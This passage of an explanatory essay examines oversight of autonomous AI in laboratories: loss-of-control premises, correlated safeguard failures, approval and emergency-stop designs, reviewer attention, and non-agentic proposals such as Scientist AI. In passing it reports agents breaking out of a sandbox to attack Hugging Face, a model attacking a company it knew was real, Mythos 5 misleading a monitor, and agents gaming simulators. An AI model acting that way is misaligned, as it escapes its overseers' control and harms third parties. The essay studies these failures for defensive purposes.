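No AI system has caused damage on the scale that premise 4 describes, so the case for the premise depends on how different kinds of harm spread. A robot stops hurting people when it stops moving, but malicious software and infectious organisms can keep spreading after someone switches off the system that released them. If the number of cases doubles every day, a 20-day delay turns one case into about a million. Research and computer access are therefore more worrying than robots for this premise, although the trials of biology novices found that mid-2025 models had little or no effect on laboratory work.

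Bengio and colleagues discuss a broader danger, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They say this requires systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use their capabilities that way, and that people deploy where they have the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the setting is and on what the system can access and has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has little opportunity, whereas an agent that can rent cloud computers could use them to run copies of itself. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

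In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Agents could then reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. Leading agents now often finish jobs that take a day or more, so this reason is out of date. Bengio and colleagues also argued that models could not reliably get past identity checks when trying to rent computers, and that a takeover would require many abilities to work together over a long period. The need to combine abilities remains an obstacle.

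Society may also learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith calls these "warning shots" and expects serious ones to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But Carlsmith gives three reasons not to rely on warning shots. Noticing a problem is easier than solving it, and training a system not to lie may teach it to lie only when nobody will detect it. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will catch. And some developers may ignore the warnings, as countries have kept emitting greenhouse gases even though scientists first calculated their warming effect in 1896.

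The 2026 incidents were warnings of this kind, and the responses varied. AISI ended its runs within an hour of noticing the problem, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted several days. Neither incident caused anything close to catastrophic damage, so they show that people can be slow to stop a system, but not how much harm it could do in the meantime. Premise 4 is therefore the least supported of the five. Waiting for direct evidence also makes less sense for this premise than for the others, because conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe.

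### Whether people will grant the access

People have already given agents wide access when it was useful. Experienced programmers let agents work without approving each action, and the Ginkgo team gave GPT-5 a computer and the internet in the hope of better results. Bengio and colleagues expect this to continue because of commercial incentives, strategic rivalry and the hope that early adoption will bring a lasting advantage. Limiting an agent's permissions takes time and money, so companies in a race have a reason to do it less.

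*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers the best reason to doubt premise 5. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition all slow the spread of a technology. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. Two of them argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption has lagged decades behind invention where safety is critical.

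If they are right, premise 5 is false for the near future, because hospitals, electricity companies and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms would not soon let one system run their computers, experiments and robots. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. An organisation might deny such an agent access simply because it does poor work.

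Their account works better for typical organisations than for the most reckless one, and a catastrophe might require only one company or government to grant the access. Institutional limits are also weakest inside AI companies, which own the computers, write their agents' permissions and need few outside approvals to experiment on their own models. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests adoption there has not taken decades.

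Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, that is, better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call this the most neglected defence. Reliable backups and spare parts for the electricity grid would be examples. Resilience does not stop people from granting access, but it reduces the damage that follows, so it counts against premise 4.

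### One system compared with three

Even if all five premises are true, joining the three kinds of access adds to the danger only if three separate systems would be safer. Suppose an order for a dangerous material has to get past a purchasing agent, the software that approves experiments and a robot that handles the bottles. Each wrongly accepts 1 dangerous order in 100. If their failures are independent, all three accept the same dangerous order with a probability of

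1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

If one model does all three jobs, a false belief that leads it to place the order may also lead it to approve the experiment and pick up the bottle. In the worst case, all three safeguards fail together 1 time in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as if they failed independently.

But three specialised systems may not be independent either. Developers often build such systems by training the same base model further for different jobs, and a blind spot in the base model can remain in all of them. Suppose some share of each system's failures has a cause that affects all three at once, while the rest are independent.

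| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of having three systems. If half the failures have a common cause, replacing the three systems with one general system only doubles the risk. Most of the protection comes from making the systems fail for different reasons, for example by using different base models or a mechanical valve that does not depend on a model.

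Nobody knows which row of the table describes real systems. Bengio and colleagues found little empirical evidence on correlated failures among agents. Errors can also spread through what systems read, as when Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. Separate systems that read one another's explanations may therefore be less independent than they appear.

A single system also has advantages. Suppose a harm requires only one failure, such as a robot dropping a bottle, and each of three systems has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is about 3% if they fail independently, but only 1% if their failures always coincide. A system that ordered a chemical and planned the experiment also has information about what is in the bottle, whereas a separate robot may have only an instruction to move it. Combining the three could therefore make everyday accidents rarer and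 the worst ones more likely, so a good record on small accidents would be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

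## Overseeing experiments a system chooses for itself

People who let a system choose its own experiments can still decide which of its choices need their approval. The choices to oversee are the question, the method, the materials, when to stop and how to use the results. In the Ginkgo project, people chose the question and wrote the robots' protocols, while GPT-5 chose the mixtures. In the Toronto project, researchers approved the question, the instrument settings and the list of samples, and the agent chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat.

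A limit on how many experiments a system can run may affect how it explores, as well as what the work costs. Liu and colleagues re-ran the Toronto agent on a simulated instrument that returned stored measurements, and varied how many it could request. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement. With a limit of 28, enough to measure every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at the 21st measurement, though this was a single run.

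People can also decide separately what happens to the results. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), researchers submitted AI-generated papers for peer review at a workshop, then withdrew all of them regardless of the verdicts. This let them see how reviewers judged the papers without adding them to the scientific record.

### Why approving a goal is not enough

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, describes a system that plans to speed up a reaction by adding all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the mixture would reach 300°C, far beyond what the reactor can handle. Adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes keeps the temperature within limits. Both plans serve the goal of finishing the reaction sooner, so a chemist who approves only that goal has not ruled out the dangerous plan.

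*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists dangerous steps towards harmless goals as a distinct risk of AI systems that do science. The hazard may be the product itself or a by-product, and it may appear immediately or years later. A person who approves a goal is probably thinking of familiar ways to reach it, but a system that explores is useful partly because it tries unfamiliar ones.

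Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who cofounded the laboratory-AI project LabOS, compares scientific AI to self-driving cars in an interview with the trade magazine GEN. Cong thinks people should set the destination but need not always drive. This arrangement works for cars because traffic law restricts every route. Someone needs to write equivalent rules for how an AI in a laboratory may pursue the goal people set.

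### Four ways to arrange approval

| Arrangement | What people do | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each experiment | Read every design before it runs | Few experiments, or dangerous ones | Slow, and attention fades |
| Approval of a range | Set limits once and leave the system free within them | Many similar experiments | Unforeseen hazards inside the range |
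| Review by sample | Read a random share of the experiments | Common faults | Rare faults |
| Automatic limits | Write rules that software or machinery enforces | Fast dangers that sensors can measure | Dangers that no rule describes |

Osprey, a control system that *Safe-SDL* discusses, uses the first arrangement. Before any hardware moves, it submits a whole plan for approval, including the order of the steps, the resources they need and a safety assessment. The plan gives the reviewer enough information to judge the experiment, which a bare request to heat a vessel to 80°C would not.

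In the Toronto project, one sign-off allowed the agent to submit any measurement within set limits. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Software refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was still setting up the campaign. Three of them were identical repeats that could have become a runaway loop. The arrangement saved researchers a great deal of attention, and the risk was low because the agent was only measuring samples that people had already prepared.

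Reviewing a random sample is a good way to find common faults. If 48 of 480 plates share a fault and a reviewer checks 24 at random, the sample will include at least one faulty plate more than 90% of the time. But only two of Ginkgo's 480 plates had fundamental flaws, and a sample of 24 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. It would miss a single dangerous plate 95% of the time.

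Sampling also often happens after the experiment. A computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. This works for analyses, because scientists can repeat them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, and a review the next morning comes too late to prevent that.

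Combining the four arrangements can make up for the weaknesses of each. Automatic limits can apply to every action, while people can approve a range of routine experiments, review a sample of those experiments to see whether the range was well chosen, and individually approve anything new or irreversible.

Cong suggests telling the AI, "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible default because the AI asks about gaps in the protocol instead of guessing. However, no protocol covers every detail, such as how long to wait between two harmless steps. To avoid asking constantly, the AI would have to judge for itself which omissions matter.

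The rule is also only a line in the model's instructions, and reminders to Mythos 5 about scope lost much of their effect within three turns. A laboratory can enforce the rule more reliably with software that holds any action not on a permitted list. In Toronto, software blocked the agent's premature attempt to use the instrument, and the agent then posted the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to review.

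### Safe-SDL, step by step

*Safe-SDL* combines several automatic limits. The first is an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system may operate. *Safe-SDL* expresses these conditions as constraints that software can check. For example, the pressure in a vessel must stay below 80% of its rated bursting pressure, and a biosafety level 2 laboratory may handle only organisms in the two lowest risk groups.

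Before each physical operation, the system goes through six steps:

1. **Create.** The AI submits a request, and the software records it along with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read.** The software reserves the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A digital twin, a simulation that sensor data keep up to date, runs the operation from start to finish.
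4. **Test.** The software checks the simulated result, and every moment on the way to it, against the constraints.
5. **Do.** The machines carry out the operation, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** Sensors check that the operation had the intended result, and the software releases the equipment.

If any step fails, the operation ends and someone must find the cause before the system can try it again.

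During the fifth step, a control barrier function limits how fast the process can approach a boundary. For temperature, the rule is

rate of rise ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

where T is the current temperature, T_max is the limit and γ sets how cautious the system is. With a limit of 100°C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by 5°C a minute at 50°C, by 1°C a minute at 90°C and by 0.1°C a minute at 99°C. If the AI asks for 4°C a minute, the controller allows it at 50°C. At 90°C it substitutes 1°C a minute, the closest permitted value. The guarantee assumes that the equipment can obey. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no command will satisfy the rule.

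Simulation is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that agents are particularly good at finding simulator flaws that let them score well without achieving the real objective. They recommend simulation as a filter, not a substitute for physical tests. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a simulator wrongly passes 5% of dangerous designs, and an agent keeps revising a dangerous plan after each rejection. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. *Safe-SDL* blocks automatic repeats of a failed operation, but in its catalyst example the AI revises the plan and resubmits it. A laboratory should therefore count rejected versions and call in a person after a few.

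*Safe-SDL* reports no test of the whole framework. It cites other researchers' benchmarks to show that language models make unsafe choices in laboratories. Those results support the need for such limits, but not the claim that the framework's limits work. The paper presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention, but does not name the reaction or report measured temperatures. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up by some of the same researchers, still lists the safety statistics as pending.

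The follow-up says a good test would measure how often the system breaks a constraint, what share of hazardous actions it intercepts, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. Testers would deliberately introduce faults, such as a slipping gripper or a lost connection, to obtain these figures. Zhang and colleagues warn that a record without accidents means little unless testers also know how many hazards the system faced.

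### How long review takes

Smith and colleagues' project at Ginkgo gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer would have to read to approve experiments. The review times below are illustrative.

| What the reviewer reads | Time for each | Total | Average over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,527 mixtures | 2 minutes | 984 hours | 38 hours a week |
| 480 plate designs | 20 minutes | 160 hours | 6 hours a week |

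Reading every mixture would be a full-time job for one person, while reading every plate would take less than a day a week. But one reviewer would need almost 43 hours to read the 128 plates in the last round, and GPT-5 reportedly needed only about an hour between rounds. More reviewers could shorten the delay, but ten times as many plates would still take ten times as many hours of review.

Reviewing plates saves time because the reviewer reads less carefully. A plate holds 78 different mixtures, so a 20-minute review allows about 15 seconds for each. That would probably have been enough in this project, because every mixture used small amounts of ordinary reagents and the validation program already checked the volumes. It is too little where one wrong mixture could injure someone. A reviewer's time is better spent on what the program cannot check, such as whether a new reagent reacts dangerously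 with the others.

### What batch review can miss

A reviewer who assesses each batch of experiments separately can approve a hazardous project one harmless piece at a time. Tang and colleagues describe malicious users who divide a project this way, but it can also happen without malice. A system searching for a stronger adhesive might make a solvent in March, a reactive powder in April and a mixture of the two in May. Each batch resembles the previous one, and the reviewer compares it with that one instead of with what the laboratory originally agreed to.

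Some of these totals are easy for software to track. *Safe-SDL* includes a limit on the combined energy that all the chemicals in a building could release, so an order that is safe by itself can still fail this check because of the chemicals already there. But nobody can tell from such a total what a set of products is for. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that safety frameworks will have to assess whole research programmes once systems generate their own hypotheses.

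A periodic review of the whole project would help. Every month, for example, a specialist who had not approved the individual batches could look at everything the system had made, learned and ordered, and consider what someone could do with all of it. The reviewer would also need to see the rejected requests, because ten refused attempts to obtain the same material may be a better warning than anything the laboratory made.

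### Stopping safely

All four arrangements assume that people or software can stop an experiment, but an abrupt stop can cause harm. Each process therefore needs a defined safe state, in which people can leave it without danger, and a way to reach that state.

| Process | A harmful way to stop | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction that gives off heat | Cut all power, including the cooling and stirring | Add no more reagent; keep cooling and stirring |
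| Robot arm holding a flask | Cut power to the gripper, which drops the flask | Lock the joints and keep the gripper closed, or put the flask down |
| Work with an infectious organism | Turn off the ventilation while a container is open | Seal the container and keep the air flowing |
| Change to a shared database | End the program halfway through | Finish or reverse the change, then withdraw the agent's access |

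The safe state also depends on the stage of the process. Before anyone adds the catalyst, a chemist can stop safely by turning off the heat. Afterwards, the reaction may continue by itself, and the safest course may be to finish it. In the Toronto study, people ended the reactions by adding sodium thiosulfate, which neutralises leftover oxidant. Abandoning the plate before that step would have left the reactions running, which would have mattered little in wells of a fifth of a millilitre but could be serious in a large tank.

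Zhang and colleagues propose that the software description of each device should include a safe state to return to, such as a safe temperature for a heater. It should also mark irreversible operations, so that the system requires higher-level approval for them or never retries them automatically. Monitoring would continue when no command is running but the material may still be changing, such as while a reaction cools or a culture grows.

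Some processes are too fast for anyone to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses an electric current to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Protection therefore has to be built in, for example by limiting the energy available. Pressure vessels have discs that burst at a set pressure even if every computer has failed. Like the separate safety functions on robots, these protections do not depend on the system that chose the experiment.

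An emergency stop also has to handle queued work. Toronto's stop refuses new submissions and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases it, while the laboratory keeps control of any measurement already under way. The design is sensible, but nobody used the stop during the physical campaign. Liu and colleagues have also not yet tested a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work and a person decides whether it should resume. A laboratory can't be sure that a stop will work until it has rehearsed one with the real equipment.

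### Widening permissions in stages

A laboratory can begin with close supervision and give a system more freedom as evidence accumulates. *Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy. At level 0 the AI only advises, at level 1 a person approves every step, and at level 2 the AI acts while a person watches continuously. At level 3 the AI works alone within strict limits, with a person on standby. Level 4 allows long periods of work with occasional checks. *Safe-SDL* describes level 5, full autonomy, as beyond current systems. A safety incident automatically returns the system to a lower level until someone has found and corrected the cause.

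To move from level 2 to level 3, the system needs a record without incidents, typically of hundreds of operations. This is too little for serious hazards. By the 3/n bound, 300 clean operations rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 100. The record also says little about new kinds of experiment, which are often the reason for widening the permission. The evidence should therefore match the particular freedom that the system will gain, as in this possible sequence:

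| New permission | Evidence to obtain first |
|---|---|
| Choose among approved measurements | Trials on stored data, where a bad choice costs nothing |
| Design new mixtures from approved materials | The share of deliberately faulty designs that the checks stop, and a specialist's review of the worst combinations the limits allow |
| Use materials that are not on the list | A hazard assessment of each one, alone and with everything else in use |
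| Work with nobody on site | Rehearsed stops, including a loss of power and of the network, with the time taken to reach a safe state |

The Toronto replays are a good example of evidence for the first permission. In 23 simulated campaigns, the agent found the best sample every time it could make at least eight measurements. A random order would reach that sample after 14.5 measurements on average. The replays used one model and one plate, so they support letting this agent choose which of several similar samples to measure. They are not evidence that it could safely choose which reactions to run. Liu and colleagues plan that as the next step, and suggest adding a chemical hazard assessment before anyone approves the limits.

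A laboratory should also widen one permission at a time, so that it can tell which ones help. Ginkgo's team did not do this. A record applies only to the model that produced it. When a developer replaces the model, the laboratory should repeat at least the fault tests, because the new version may fail in different ways.

### What research committees offer

Universities and hospitals already have committees that can refuse an experiment. Biosafety committees review work with infectious or genetically modified organisms and decide what containment it needs. Animal-research committees ask whether a study needs animals, whether it could use fewer and how the researchers will limit suffering. Human-subject committees protect the people who take part in research. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype AI assistant for ethics applications, notes that most jurisdictions legally require ethics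 review for biomedical studies because of grave abuses in past experiments.

These committees are independent, because their members do not depend on the project's success. They also already approve ranges of actions, since a committee typically reviews a protocol rather than each injection or interview, and researchers must come back if they want to change it. This is close to Cong's rule, with the important difference that an institution enforces it.

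Committees can handle research by AI systems when a person brings it to them. The University of British Columbia's behavioural research ethics board approved a study in which researchers sent AI-generated papers to human reviewers. The researchers told the reviewers that a few submissions came from an AI, but not which ones, and let them decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. The board could treat this as an ordinary application because the computer scientist Jeff Clune, as principal investigator, was responsible for the study.

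Committee review fails in several ways when a system chooses experiments continuously. A committee that meets once a month would have faced about 80 new Ginkgo plates at each meeting. It could approve a range of experiments instead, but a system that explores keeps reaching the edge of its range. If every extension took a month, researchers would be encouraged to ask for very wide limits at the start. Critics cited in *EthicAlly* already complain that compulsory review can become a "tick box exercise" and that rules designed for biomedicine fit more flexible research poorly. An AI assistant may help researchers prepare applications faster, but this gives committees more to read in the same amount of time.

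The committees' reviews also have gaps. Most chemistry involves no people, animals or organisms, so none of the three would normally review it. Under American federal rules, human-subject committees should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study, so their review largely excludes how results are used.

The lack of a responsible investigator is harder to fix. Committees rely on a person who understands the experiment, can explain why it is necessary and will face consequences for breaking the rules. If a system designs an experiment overnight, there may be no such person. *Safe-SDL* divides the responsibility, making scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and equipment suppliers for correct execution. But if the purpose was lawful, the limits seemed reasonable and the equipment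 worked properly, nobody may be responsible for a hazard that still arises. A laboratory could avoid this by naming one person for each approved range of experiments who is responsible for all of them and can withdraw the approval at any time. That person would have a strong reason to keep the range small enough to understand.

### When review becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that reviewers will end up approving whatever the system proposes. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures while they lose the skills needed to deal with them. For example, someone who has pipetted for years can feel when a pipette is not working properly, but a scientist who trains in an automated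 laboratory may never learn to do this. Better systems make the problem harder, because they fail less often and in ways that are more difficult to understand.

The Ginkgo figures show why such a decline would be hard to notice. A reviewer who approved all 480 plates without reading them would have been right about 478, or 99.6%. A careful reviewer would have had almost the same record, so a laboratory can't use the record to tell whether anyone is paying attention.

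Nobody yet knows how quickly reviewers in automated laboratories lose attention. The article by da Silva and colleagues is an opinion piece without new data, and some of the surveys it cites are evidence against its argument. In a survey by the publisher Wiley, the share of researchers who use AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI's false statements rose from 51% to 64%. Scientists are evidently not becoming uncritical, but a reviewer who worries about errors in general can still miss a particular one.

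A laboratory can best answer the critics by measuring its reviewers' attention. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A laboratory could mix faulty designs into the review queue, with a block that prevents them from running, and record how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the laboratory knows that human review is stopping roughly 60% of such faults and can set its other safeguards accordingly. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 might be missing up to about 14% of such faults, so the test has to continue. The test also covers only the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

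Reviewers work better when they have fewer, more important decisions to make. If automatic limits handle volumes and temperatures, people can concentrate on new materials, irreversible steps and the project's overall direction. An interface can require reviewers to predict the highest temperature or name the main hazard before showing them the system's answer. These tasks are harder to do without thinking than pressing a button. Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need periods of work without agents to preserve their skills, and the same could apply to reviewers.

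These measures are designed for a system that makes mistakes, but one that actively tried to avoid oversight would also require controls it could not influence. The measures also take time, which weakens the commercial case for automation. If a laboratory finds that its reviewers miss most of the planted faults, it can hire more reviewers. If that does not help, it should narrow what the system may do until the reviewers can keep up.

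## The case for narrower or less agentic systems

Developers could reduce the need for oversight by building systems that do less on their own. One proposal is to stop short of full autonomy, another is to divide the work among many limited programs, and the most ambitious is to build a highly intelligent system with no goals.

### Keeping people in control of the code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue from two premises. Risks to people rise as people hand over more control, and full autonomy brings no clear benefit that would justify the extra risk. They distinguish five levels by how much the model controls:

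| System | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program just displays its output |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, because the model writes and runs new code |

At the first four levels, developers control the code, so they can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block.

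To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, using research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. They reason carefully about what could go wrong but don't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. They also find that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, so the second premise depends on semi-autonomous systems providing most of those benefits. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

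Which agents the proposal would forbid is unclear. Programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code constantly write and run new code, which puts them at the top level of the table. But the paper's definition of full autonomy also requires that the code go "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a secure sandbox might not qualify. On that reading, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face became fully autonomous when they broke out of their sandbox, and a developer may discover only afterwards that an agent has become fully autonomous.

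### Dividing the work among services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", which would divide work among many bounded systems. A bounded system does a defined job with limited resources and then stops. The argument has roughly three premises:

- People mostly want particular jobs done, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit.
- A system that does one such job has little need for lasting goals or wide access.
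- A large enough collection of these systems could do nearly everything that a general agent could.

If all three are true, people could have the benefits of general ability without building a general agent. The third is the least certain, because large projects also need something to divide up the work and respond when the plan fails.

Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a contribution to an online discussion, quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

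### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, leads work on a system called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make an argument with four main premises:

1. An AI system with superhuman abilities and goals that conflict with people's could cause a catastrophe.
2. Current training can give systems such goals, because they learn by imitating people and by earning rewards.
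3. A system can learn to predict the world, including the behaviour of agents, without acquiring goals.
4. Predictions and explanations would provide many of the benefits that people want from AI.

They conclude that developers should favour such predictors over general agents because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is and the harm could be extreme.

The incidents of 2026 only partly support premise 2. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio notes that some of the agents' actions would be crimes if a person took them. But those agents were pursuing assigned tasks by unacceptable means, and investigators found no unrelated goals.

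Premise 3 is the most contested. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency down into intelligence, goals and the range of actions a system can take. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. A physics simulation, for example, can predict where a meteor will land without preferring one place to another.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

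LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a detailed design.

Software first rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. The sentence "This electrolyte does not burn" becomes a record that a particular company made that claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as facts. The system can then use the company's claim as evidence without treating it as true or learning to write like the company.

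A neural network called the predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the data. For harder questions, a component called the explainer suggests other statements that might account for the answer. Suppose a chemist asks whether a battery will keep 80% of its capacity after 500 charges. The explainer suggests that a protective layer may form on one electrode. The predictor gives the layer a 60% chance of forming, and gives the battery a 70% chance of lasting with the layer and a 10% chance without it. The answer is

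0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, or 46%

The chemist can also see the reasoning about the layer and check it.

Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, and developers cannot choose between two versions by comparing the effects of their answers in use. Later events can enter the data for a future version, but only as observations to explain. Silver and Sutton propose the opposite approach, training agents on the results of their actions.

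Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, a check on its own answers or on another agent's actions. Ordinary software would ask the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead (p₁) and if it does not (p₀). It would block the action if

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a threshold that people set. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it. But an action that raises the chance from 30% to 50% scores only 0.8 and would pass, even though it adds far more harm. The formula measures relative increases, so a guardrail for situations that are already dangerous would also need a limit on the absolute increase.

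### What the safety argument covers

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If networks were generated at random and grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most 1 in a million.

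Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Measuring R directly would be very difficult because a randomly generated network almost never predicts well enough to belong in the relevant groups.

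The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build around the predictor. Honest mistakes matter in a laboratory, where one wrong prediction that a mixture is stable could lead to a fire.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published a mathematical framework and a design, but no test of a working Scientist AI. Its safety paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to check the paper's assumptions.

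LawZero's research page lists one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The result may help show whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

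LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says the guardrail will be the first use.

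A good test of the guardrail would be to run it on the Mythos 5 transcripts, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. Scientist AI should record that claim as something the model wrote, not as a fact about the environment. If the guardrail still missed most of the actions, the separation of facts from claims would not be working as intended.

### Whether agents will win anyway

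Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving information will lose to agents, for two reasons. The first is that human involvement limits speed. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the person has no such limit.

The other reason is that agents can choose their data, which helps them learn better. An experimenter who looks at early results and concentrates on the most uncertain cases can gain 50% or more in precision over one who divides the measurements evenly. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a system that cannot act.

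That last argument assumes that the agent has learned when to stop, but Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Choosing data also requires much less freedom than Gwern's conclusion suggests. The Toronto agent chose its measurements from a list of 28 samples and didn't need a bank account or control of a robot.

Defenders of Scientist AI reply that its probabilities are enough to design experiments. A separate program could calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, and a person could decide whether to run it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares the system to a theoretical scientist, not an experimental one. If two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would give weight to both without looking for an experiment to decide between them.

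*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system may be unable to understand causes without acting. But Scientist AI could learn about many causes from experiments that people have run. Where nobody has yet run the right experiment, it could only report its uncertainty.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that competition favours more autonomous systems and say that only global coordination can solve this. The guardrail is partly a fallback in case coordination fails, since it could check the agents that companies build anyway.

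### Joining the parts

Someone could create the general agent that Drexler's proposal was meant to avoid by connecting bounded services to a planning service that assigns them jobs and reacts to their results. Scientist AI has the same weakness. Its designers acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal and reporting what happened after each action.

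One reply is that general systems carry this danger too. The contribution that quotes Drexler points out that people who can build a safe general agent can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one. Separate services also give people places to intervene, because a purchasing program can reject an order from the planner. This protection is weaker if the services share a base model and fail together, or if one account has permission to use them all.

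### Advice that people follow

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through the people who act on its answers. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of "tool AI", gave Google Maps as an example in 2011, because it displays a route that the driver can ignore. Gwern replied that drivers follow the directions, which can change the traffic for everyone. People also check answers less as they come to trust the system.

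An AI that only answers questions may recommend building an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal may be to use the AI, since it is probably the most capable resource available.

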